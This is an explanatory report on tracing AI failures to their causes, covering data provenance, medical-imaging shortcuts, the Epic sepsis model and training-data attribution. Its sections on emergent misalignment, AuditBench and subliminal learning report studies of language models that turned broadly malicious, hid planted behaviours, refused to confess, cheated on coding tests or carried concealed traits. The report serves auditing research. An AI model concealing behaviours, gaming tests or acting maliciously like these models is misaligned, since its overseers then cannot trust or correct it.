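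Later work has found the same effect in speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a speech model with six seeds and measured its word error rate, roughly the share of words that a system gets wrong. On held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the collection used for training, the six results were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A developer who picked the seed with the best LibriSpeech result would have deployed the one with the worst result on Common Voice. All six runs started from the same fitted parameters, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training.

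Some of the wider spread arose because Common Voice is harder, and error rates can vary more when they are higher. To allow for this, the paper divided each spread (the standard deviation) by the average error rate on the same recordings. The result was 1.1% on the easy familiar recordings, 4.7% on harder ones from the same collection and 18.6% on Common Voice. The change of conditions therefore explains most of the increase.

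Chance of this kind can also make a fix appear to work. Suppose the developer of the pedestrian model adds labels, trains again and finds that the misses at dusk have gone. The labels may have cured the fault, or the new run may have had a more favourable random seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines this problem in medical imaging. If two runs of the same design can differ by a statistically significant margin, a significant difference between two designs is weaker evidence that one is better. When the paper's simulations add the variation between seeds to the usual uncertainty, it takes stronger evidence to show that one model is superior. One successful retraining is therefore weak evidence for a diagnosis, and an investigator needs several runs with the change and several without it.

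### Emergent misalignment

All the suspected causes of the dusk accident involve pictures of pedestrians, but a language model's failure can have no visible connection to its cause. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of the work in January 2026.

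*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in Betley and colleagues' experiment, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 pre-registered questions. The misaligned answers included praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes. Betley and colleagues also ran a control that presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its insecurity.

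Someone who had only the bad answers would probably have searched the training data for extremist text. A set of programming exercises would be among the last places to look. (In subliminal learning, another effect of this sort, a model picks up a trait from data in which a reader can find no trace of it.)

Many other datasets produce the same symptom. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with insecure code, then tried bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each area they generated 6,000 questions and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any one of these areas made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car maintenance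 advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

The training procedure can vary as well. Wang and colleagues produced the misalignment in a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, in which the model is given no example answers and receives only a score for its own answers. Removing the earlier safety training made little difference when they fine-tuned on examples, but it made the misalignment worse under reinforcement learning. An investigator could not tell from a model's bad answers alone whether it had learned from bad examples or from rewards for bad answers.

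Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce some misaligned answers. In *Position*, a critique of how researchers study humanlike failures in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on unpopular tastes in music and art, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. With a dataset of toilet humour and similar material, the rate was 4.52%. A modest rate of misaligned answers therefore doesn't establish that anyone trained the model on malicious or incorrect data.

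The rates depend on how researchers count misaligned answers. In most of these experiments, another language model grades the answers, and anything beyond a chosen threshold counts as misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different graders and slightly different rules at the threshold, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Nadaf's own experiment, on a much smaller model than GPT-4o, did not reproduce the original contrast in judged answers. Models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as course material. The contrast did appear in a more sensitive measurement of the first training step. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect brittle. Its misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but most of this recovery depended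 on differences in response length.

The symptom can still help identify the cause, because the misbehaviour differs in detail from one cause to another. Wang and colleagues compared their models on a broader set of questions. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended illegal acts less often than those trained on obviously wrong advice. As in the dusk example, what matters is how likely the evidence is under each cause, and a detailed profile of misbehaviour could raise the ratio between those chances. But Wang and colleagues could interpret the profiles only because they had trained all the models themselves and knew what each had learned. An outside investigator would need a similar set of reference models,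 and building it would require a good guess at the candidate causes.

### Rival explanations of the same effect

Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Wang and colleagues attribute the effects to personas. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the large body of text it is first trained on, including villains and people who give sarcastic bad advice. Later training on wrong answers can make such a character more active, because that makes wrong answers more likely, and the model then shows the character's other habits too.

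To test this, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature directly and saw the behaviour change.

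Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test questions lay from the fine-tuning data. The nearer a question was to the data, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged -0.73, where -1 is a perfect inverse ordering. This figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts malice for a single question, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of the network that worked best. But the pattern held across many layers and was almost absent in the models before fine-tuning.

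They also rewrote datasets into another format while keeping the content, for instance by turning medical advice into code. This alone cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. Format should matter less than that if fine-tuning simply activates an evil persona. The internal direction they associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. When they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. This result is hard to reconcile with a single persona that works the same way in every case, but it may be consistent with several related personas.

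Nadaf's experiments support the idea that a shared structure exists before fine-tuning. He extracted a small set of internal directions from a model that had not been fine-tuned, by comparing its activity when it treated the same text as a reckless speaker's and as a careful speaker's. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. But the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice it was trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its ability to portray any bad character. The evidence also comes from a single model.

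If such a structure comes from pretraining, the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data both contributed to the failure. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely related to the features that drive misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. A developer could in principle change either set of data, but leaving out 6,000 programming exercises is far more practical than filtering such stories out of the web data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts how well it will behave on particular questions afterwards. Both results suggest the same exercises could do more harm to one model than to another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026),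 however, describes why narrow data generalise so broadly as a contested question.

An investigator doesn't always need to know how bad fine-tuning data produces the effect. Controlled comparisons have established that such data can cause it, since models trained on matching correct data don't show it, and this is enough for a developer to know what to remove. The mechanism is still disputed, and it matters more to a developer who wants to predict which future datasets will cause trouble.

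### Probing the system with new inputs

However, an investigator with access to the system doesn't have to wait for more failures. They can test the system on new inputs, and a well-chosen input can distinguish between causes that all fit the original accident.

In the dusk case, the investigator could first show the model dusk pictures taken with the original camera. If the misses continue, the replacement camera did not cause them. The investigator could then test dim figures close enough to the car to cover many pixels. If the model misses them too, low resolution is a poor explanation. If these tests rule out both causes completely, the remaining two are too few dusk pictures, with a probability of 0.53, and missing labels, with a probability of 0.47. The investigator has halved the list without seeing any development records, but the last two causes are still hard to tell apart because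 either could leave a model that treats dim figures as background. A model trained on unlabelled figures might be more confident in its mistake than one that had seen few of them, but to use that difference, the investigator would need to know how confident each kind of model normally is.

For language models, the best test of how far probing can go is an experiment in which the right answer is known. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours from a list of 14. Some of the models flatter the user, one group secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at the AI company Anthropic. They then trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. An AI agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent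 could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat, where it could write messages and set the system prompt. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best tool, which uses another language model to write many varied openings of ordinary text, has the target continue them, and gives the agent all the results. When the agent had to write such openings itself, it did no better than with plain chat, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the tool for doing so. Much of the gain seems to come from varied inputs.

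Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did worse than the best behavioural tools. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger kind, the same tools made the agent slightly less successful than plain chat did. One of them, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those faults.

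A determined investigator could probably do better than these figures suggest. The agent was a small model with a limited budget, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of the same tools. On the other hand, ten guesses is generous, and a behaviour that researchers plant through narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually during long post-training. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and then strongly against confession, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

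Finding relevant evidence was often easier than working out what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the format of programming contests, which was a strong hint. The agent investigating the model responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding and did not identify the cheating.

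### What a model does and why it does it

An agent succeeds in AuditBench by naming what a model does, and doesn't have to explain how the model came to do it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in four models, using two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. One model learned flattery from example conversations, and another learned it from invented documents reporting that the model flatters people. An agent that answered "this model flatters its users" would score full marks on both. A developer who wanted to repair them would have to remove the conversations from one model's training data and the documents from the other's.

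Behavioural evidence sometimes leads back to the training data, as it did with the models that praised Anthropic's staff. When a tool made such a model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic, apparently because its training conversations had been full of them. With this hint, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work in which the internal effects of narrow fine-tuning revealed the subject of the training data. Investigators should try such methods, especially when the developer won't hand over the data. But the methods depend on training narrow enough to leave a recognisable trace, and training on a mixture of thousands of sources may not leave one.

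Sometimes no test of the finished model could identify the cause. Suppose one engineer's filter deletes a thousand dark pictures from the pedestrian dataset. Another engineer keeps the pictures, but a setting in the training script gives them a weight of zero, so mistakes on them don't count. In the simplest form of training, where every step uses the whole dataset, the two runs can produce exactly the same fitted numbers. The models would then give the same answer to every picture, with the same internal activity, even though one fault is in the data and the other is in the training procedure.

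The repairs still differ. The first engineer has to restore the missing pictures. If the second engineer's script gives zero weight to every dark picture, collecting a thousand more would change nothing.

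## What the history of the training data reveals

An investigator who can't tell by testing the model whether a picture was deleted or given a weight of zero may be able to tell from the dataset's history. If an earlier version contains a thousand dark pictures that a later version lacks, and an engineer ran a filter in between, the investigator should look at the filter. If every version contains the pictures, the fault is probably in a later step, such as the training script. These comparisons depend on data provenance, so they work only if someone recorded the right details while building the dataset.

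### What a usable record contains

Kaestner, in *Versioning, Provenance, and Reproducability*, a set of lecture slides on software engineering for AI, would have the record also give the time of each change to the data and the reason for it. For the pedestrian model, a usable record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Field | Example entry | A fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
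| Source | Test cars 3 to 9, city centre | One district or camera supplies nearly all the pictures |
| Date and time | 4 March, 12:10 | Hardly any pictures come from dusk |
| Collection method | One frame every ten seconds | The cars recorded only when a driver pressed a button |
| Labeller and instructions | Contractor B, guideline version 3 | The guideline tells labellers to skip small figures |
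| Filters and transformations | Dropped very dark frames, shrank the rest | The filter removed most evening frames |
| Version hash | A string of letters and digits | The developer trained on a different version from the one under audit |
| Share in the training mixture | 6% of the examples used | A source is large on disk but hardly used |
| Generating model, for synthetic data | Name, dated version, prompt, settings | The generator draws people at dusk too brightly |

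A version hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single label changes the code, so an investigator can use it to check that the dataset under examination is the one used to train the model. Each source's share of the training mixture needs its own entry because training programs often draw on some sources more heavily than others.

Synthetic data need more detailed records because each example is the output of a model. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) proposes recording the generator's version, its prompt, its temperature (the setting for how random its output is), the code that ran it, and the rule for choosing which outputs to keep. It also proposes giving every link in the record a type, such as "generated from", "selected into" or "reviewed as". The paper's own dataset of invented Japanese care handovers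 contains deliberately planted errors, warnings from an automatic check, and corrections by people. If the record grouped all three under "defect", someone could mistake a planted error for one that the check had caught.

### From a group of failures to a data source

Suppose the fleet operator has records of 300 missed pedestrians. The investigator first finds out which version of the model was running at each miss. If the cars log the model version with every prediction, as Kaestner recommends, the investigator can look it up. The version identifies the training run, and the run identifies the dataset by its hash.

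Next the investigator compares the misses with successful detections from the same cars. For example, 80% of the misses might involve a distant person at dusk, compared with only 10% of the detections. The first figure would mean little on its own, because the cars might do most of their driving at dusk.

The investigator then pulls out the training pictures that show distant people at dusk and sorts them by each field of the record. Contractor A labelled 3,000 of these 5,000 pictures, and contractor B labelled the other 2,000. The investigator rechecks 200 pictures from each contractor and finds that A's staff left out 4% of the people and B's staff left out 45%. B's instructions contain a rule to ignore any figure shorter than 30 pixels. The investigator now suspects that these omissions contributed to the failure and can try a small repair, which is to relabel B's 2,000 pictures.

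Linking failures to training images is the weak step. A missed pedestrian can't be traced directly to a particular contractor, so the investigator has to look for features that the failures and the training images share, and may pick the wrong ones. Methods that score individual training examples can help when nobody can identify what the failures have in common.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

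Medicine has the best-documented cases of this sort of search. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured their models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

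A model trained on chest X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sites combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. When the two sites were scored separately, it reached only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on NIH's. A combined score well above both separate scores would be strange if the model were relying only on the lungs.

The explanation is that the labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's. In the combined test, a model can therefore rank many pairs of patients correctly just by recognising which hospital took the X-ray. A rule that ranked patients by hospital and ignored the X-rays scored 0.861. Recognising the hospital was also easy, and a network trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on the patient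 to mark left and right, but most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Part of the gap in disease rates came from the labelling. Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that read radiologists' reports and counted an image as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The patients also differed. Most of Mount Sinai's images were of inpatients too unwell to travel to the radiology department.

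To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of the same size and overall pneumonia rate, varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise at the training hospitals is well supported, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. The original combined model did somewhat better in Indiana than models trained on either hospital alone, so pooling the data may not have harmed its performance there, but it greatly inflated the internal test score.

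Anyone with X-rays and diagnoses from a new hospital could have found the drop in performance, even without development records. To explain it, the researchers needed to know which hospital each training picture came from and how it was labelled. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient pictures from its emergency-department pictures without a mistake. The records didn't list the scanner, so the researchers had to look through the images by hand to learn why. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its pictures with the colours inverted.

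Early in the pandemic, developers often took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and their other X-rays from a different one, as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) described in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Source and diagnosis then coincided almost completely, so a model could score well by recognizing either one. The models did extremely well on held-out X-rays from the same collections and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A table of source against diagnosis would have revealed the danger before anyone trained a model.

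### Cost as a label for need

A dataset can also cause a model to fail even when every entry is accurate. Many American health systems use software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra help to people with complicated illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one widely used product using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

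The researchers compared patients to whom the algorithm gave the same risk score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. If the algorithm had treated equally sick people equally, the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could establish this from the scores and the patients' medical records, all of which come from use.

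The algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed because its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the problem. Checking the data for missing patients or mistyped entries would not have revealed it either, because the cost figures could all be correct. To find the cause, an investigator needed to know how the developers had defined the training label.

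The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of patients with the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This difference is good evidence that the label caused much of the disparity. One could also call this a fault in the training procedure, since the label defines what the model is trained to predict, but the repair is the same.

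### The disputed case of the Epic sepsis model

In the third case, people still disagree about the cause. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

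Later studies mostly agree that Epic's sepsis model did worse than advertised. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which covers 922,754 patients or stays, finds an average AUC of 0.65, compared with Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. Results varied widely from site to site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

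Nobody needed development records to find these problems. A hospital needs only the scores and a way to determine which patients had sepsis, but explaining the problems is harder. Epic objected at the time that the Michigan researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A better threshold could change how many cases the alerts miss, but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

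Santoro (2026) blames the hospital's records in an opinion piece, *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* He says staff entered laboratory results and vital signs late or in fields that the model could not read, so a doctor using the same records would have had the same trouble. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) instead suggest three possible causes in the model's development: it used antibiotics as a predictor, its results had been compared against "nonclinical" labels, and it didn't work as well at new hospitals. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that raises its score after the order can look accurate on old records without giving the doctor any warning.

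The same study offers a way to test Santoro's explanation. Epic released a second version in 2022, and the researchers ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, including the University of Michigan. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. If poor records had been the whole problem, a new model using those records should have performed poorly too. But Epic had also fine-tuned the new version on each site's own past data, so it may have adapted to how each site keeps records. Epic had also changed the type of model, and says it addressed the earlier criticisms of its method. Because Epic made these changes together, we can't tell which of them improved the results.

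Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measure performance. At Michigan, the new version scored 0.82 when the researchers counted each hospital stay once, and 0.75 when they counted every prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours. To settle the rest, an investigator would need the old model's list of predictors, the exact definition of its label, the hospitals and dates its training data came from, and a log of which inputs were missing at each prediction. The question still matters in practice because more than 100 organisations were using the old version in August 2025.

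### Subliminal learning

In all three medical cases, someone who inspected the training data closely enough could find the suspect feature. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) identified a phenomenon, which they named subliminal learning, where inspecting the data does not help. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A developer gives a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love owls" and asks it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers. The developer then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student never receives the instruction about owls, yet afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

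Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the starting point that teacher and student share. Making a model prefer owls slightly shifts many of its internal numbers, which also changes the digits it tends to write. A student that starts from the same internal numbers can match those digits most easily through similar shifts, which also give it the preference for owls. A student that starts from different numbers would match the digits in some other way.

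In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models from the Pythia family to test how closely related the teacher and student models have to be. They counted how often a student became more likely to name the animal than every student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median rise in those runs of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different starting values and had read their original training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between models with different architectures. A related base model is therefore very important for a strong effect, at least with number lists, but not strictly necessary. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to need long training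 that made the student worse at language in general.

Whether a dataset looks harmless can also depend on how the model is trained. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues dispute this. In one of their experiments, with 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters were all trained. But with 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also picked up the preference strongly.

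Nief and colleagues also found that a student's learned preference can be hard to detect when it is tested without the system prompt used in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. With an empty system prompt, 13.0% did, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

Reading the data does not reveal the problem because no single list looks suspicious. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher model's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. These scrambled lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So at least part of the signal can be a slight excess of some numbers across thousands of lists. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) conclude in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic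 Distillation* that standard audits of the input data would miss it.

Investigators can judge an excess in the lists only by comparing it with what the generating model would normally write, so it helps to have a record of which model that was. They can then have the model write new lists without the instruction and compare the two sets. They can also check whether it shares a base model with the student and test it directly for the trait.

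Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, measured how much this knowledge helps with a related effect, in which the teacher writes ordinary text answers and a filter removes every mention of the hidden subject. They converted the answers into numerical summaries of their meaning, subtracted those of clean answers to the same questions, and looked for topics close to the difference. When the clean answers came from the same model as the biased ones, the method flagged the right subject in 97% of cases and a wrong one in 7%. With clean answers from other models, those figures were 57% and 11%. The datasets were easy to diagnose because every answer came from a biased teacher and each dataset had only one bias. According to Feng and colleagues, people and language models can often spot faint traces of the subject by reading this kind of text,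 so the case for an invisible signal is stronger for number lists.

The record should also cover models that only score text written by the model being trained. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all of its own training text and the teacher only supplied its probabilities for each next word, so an auditor would have had no text by the teacher to read. The preference still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models.

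### How good the records are in practice

Researchers have proposed standard forms for documenting datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and what people should not use it for. A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, so an investigator can learn from it that labels came from billing records, but not which contractor labelled a particular picture.

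Interviews suggest that the work behind such forms often loses out to other work. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan et al., 2021) draws on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. It uses the term "data cascades" for data problems that build up and cause harm later, often long after anyone could easily fix them. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and about a fifth had experienced one triggered by poor documentation across organisations. Most of them worked in demanding fields such as health and farming, so the 92% may not hold for the whole industry.

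The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 public text datasets. The audit, published in 2024, found that popular hosting sites left out the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong licence for others. A later audit covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. An accident investigator may not need licence information, but if something so basic wasn't recorded, the labelling instructions probably weren't either.

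Records of cleaning steps can also fail because the code no longer runs. Data scientists often write these steps in notebooks, and Kaestner cites a 2019 study of 1.4 million notebooks in which only 24% ran to the end without a problem.

Even people who care about provenance leave gaps in their records. Chang and Zhu examined 113 speech clips from their own pipeline in 2026 and found that every clip had its audio, transcript and list of facts. But the records identified the generating models by aliases that can point to different versions from month to month. They also omitted the version of the speech software, and one of the prompts used for checking had no version number. The company Chang and Zhu work for may charge for access to this data, which gives them a reason to present provenance as valuable but, if anything, makes the faults they report in their own records more believable.

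### From a suspect source to a cause

Chang and Zhu call provenance "necessary but not sufficient" for explaining a model's behaviour. A complete record can show that an example came from a certain source and went into a certain training run, but not that the model would have behaved differently without it.

In the dusk example, contractor B's pictures had many missing labels, and the model failed on scenes that resembled them. But suppose contractor B had labelled all the pictures from one rainy city, where the cars carried older cameras. The missing labels, the rain and the cameras would then all occur in the same pictures, and each would be an equally plausible cause of the failures. If contractor B had also labelled some pictures from other cities, the investigator could compare those with contractor A's. Otherwise, the investigator could not separate the three causes using the existing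 record.

A data source can also appear to be linked to failures by chance. An investigator who checks 200 sources with a test that wrongly flags one in twenty should expect about ten false alarms, even if none of the sources contributed to the failures. Repeating the test on the flagged sources with a new set of failures would rule out most of these false alarms.

The X-ray and care-management cases were convincing because the researchers tested the suspected cause after finding a correlation. Zech and colleagues varied the disease rates in data from the same hospitals, and Obermeyer and colleagues used a different label for the same patients. In both cases the model's behaviour changed with the suspected factor. Nobody outside Epic could run such a test on the sepsis model, because outsiders had neither its training data nor the code to retrain it.

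## Tracing a failure to particular training examples

In the dusk example, the investigator could search the provenance records because the missed pedestrians visibly resembled one contractor's pictures. When there is no visible resemblance, the investigator can use training-data attribution to score every training example by its estimated influence on a particular failure, then examine the highest-scoring examples first.

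### Removing an example and training again

Most attribution methods try to approximate counterfactual retraining in which the only change is the deletion of one training example. In the earlier notation, T is training, D the data, A the architecture, P the training procedure and s the seed. The effect of an example z on a failure f is then:

effect(z) = ℓ(f, T(D without z, A, P, s)) − ℓ(f, T(D, A, P, s))

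Here f is the input together with the wrong output, and ℓ is the loss, which is lower when the model is more likely to give that output. If deleting z raises the loss, the model has become less likely to fail in this way, so z contributed to the failure.

To score each example in a dataset of 400,000 by deleting it and retraining the model, the developer would need 400,000 new training runs. The results would also be noisy, because changing only the random seed may alter the model more than deleting one example does.

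Duplicates cause another problem, which more computing power would not solve. Suppose the pedestrian dataset contains two copies of the same 500 mislabelled pictures, and either copy is enough to make the model ignore dim figures. If someone deleted one copy and retrained the model, it would still ignore dim figures because of the other. Someone who tested each copy separately would wrongly conclude that neither caused the failure.

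### Estimates from gradients

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. They estimate the effect of deleting an example without any retraining:

effect(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(f, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

In this formula, n is the number of training examples and θ is the model's fitted numbers. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) lists how fast the loss on z would rise if each fitted number rose slightly. The gradient ∇ℓ(f, θ) is the same list for the failure, and the ᵀ transposes it so that the product is a single number. The Hessian, H, is a square table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as each fitted number changes. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the data constraining some fitted numbers more tightly than others. The result is large when the adjustments that fit z also make the failure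 more likely.

The Hessian is the main obstacle. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, but a neural network's loss doesn't have that shape.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, does without the Hessian and follows the course of training instead. A training step on z shifts the fitted numbers in the direction that lowers the loss on z. If the gradients of z and f point the same way, the same shift also makes the failure more likely. TracIn adds up this agreement over several saved checkpoints:

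score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(f, θₜ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints t. At each checkpoint, θₜ stands for the model's fitted numbers and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

In an invented example, a model has two fitted numbers, one checkpoint and a learning rate of 0.1. If the failure has the gradient (2, 1) and a mislabelled picture has (3, 0), the picture scores 0.1 × (6 + 0) = 0.6. A strange picture with the gradient (30, −50) scores 0.1 × (60 − 50) = 1.0, which is higher only because its gradient is so long. Some later methods therefore divide each dot product by the lengths of both gradients to get the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. The mislabelled picture then gets 0.89 and the strange one 0.08. LESS, a 2024 method for language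 models, also allows for Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each fitted number separately.

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, return to retraining but make each run count for many examples. Researchers train thousands of models, each on a different random part of the data, and measure how strongly each model shows the failure. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

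predicted strength of the failure = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the model's training data included example i and 0 if not, w₀ is a constant, and the fitted weight wᵢ is the example's score. Some of the training runs leave out both copies of a duplicated picture, so datamodels can detect contributors that deleting one example at a time would miss. But training thousands of large language models to explain one answer is not feasible.

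### Comparing internal representations

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 use activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that the effect of one example on a language model is spread so thinly over billions of parameters that parameter gradients don't give a clear signal. Their method, RepT, gives each example a signature made of two lists from one layer of the network. One list is the activations at the end of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the start of the response, which describes how those activations would have to change to produce that response. An example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and the failure's.

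A RepT score measures resemblance. TracIn is derived from how a training step changes the model, but no similar derivation connects a RepT score to the effect of deleting an example. Only tests can therefore establish whether high-scoring examples cause the failure.

All these methods need the training data. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | What it needs besides the training data |
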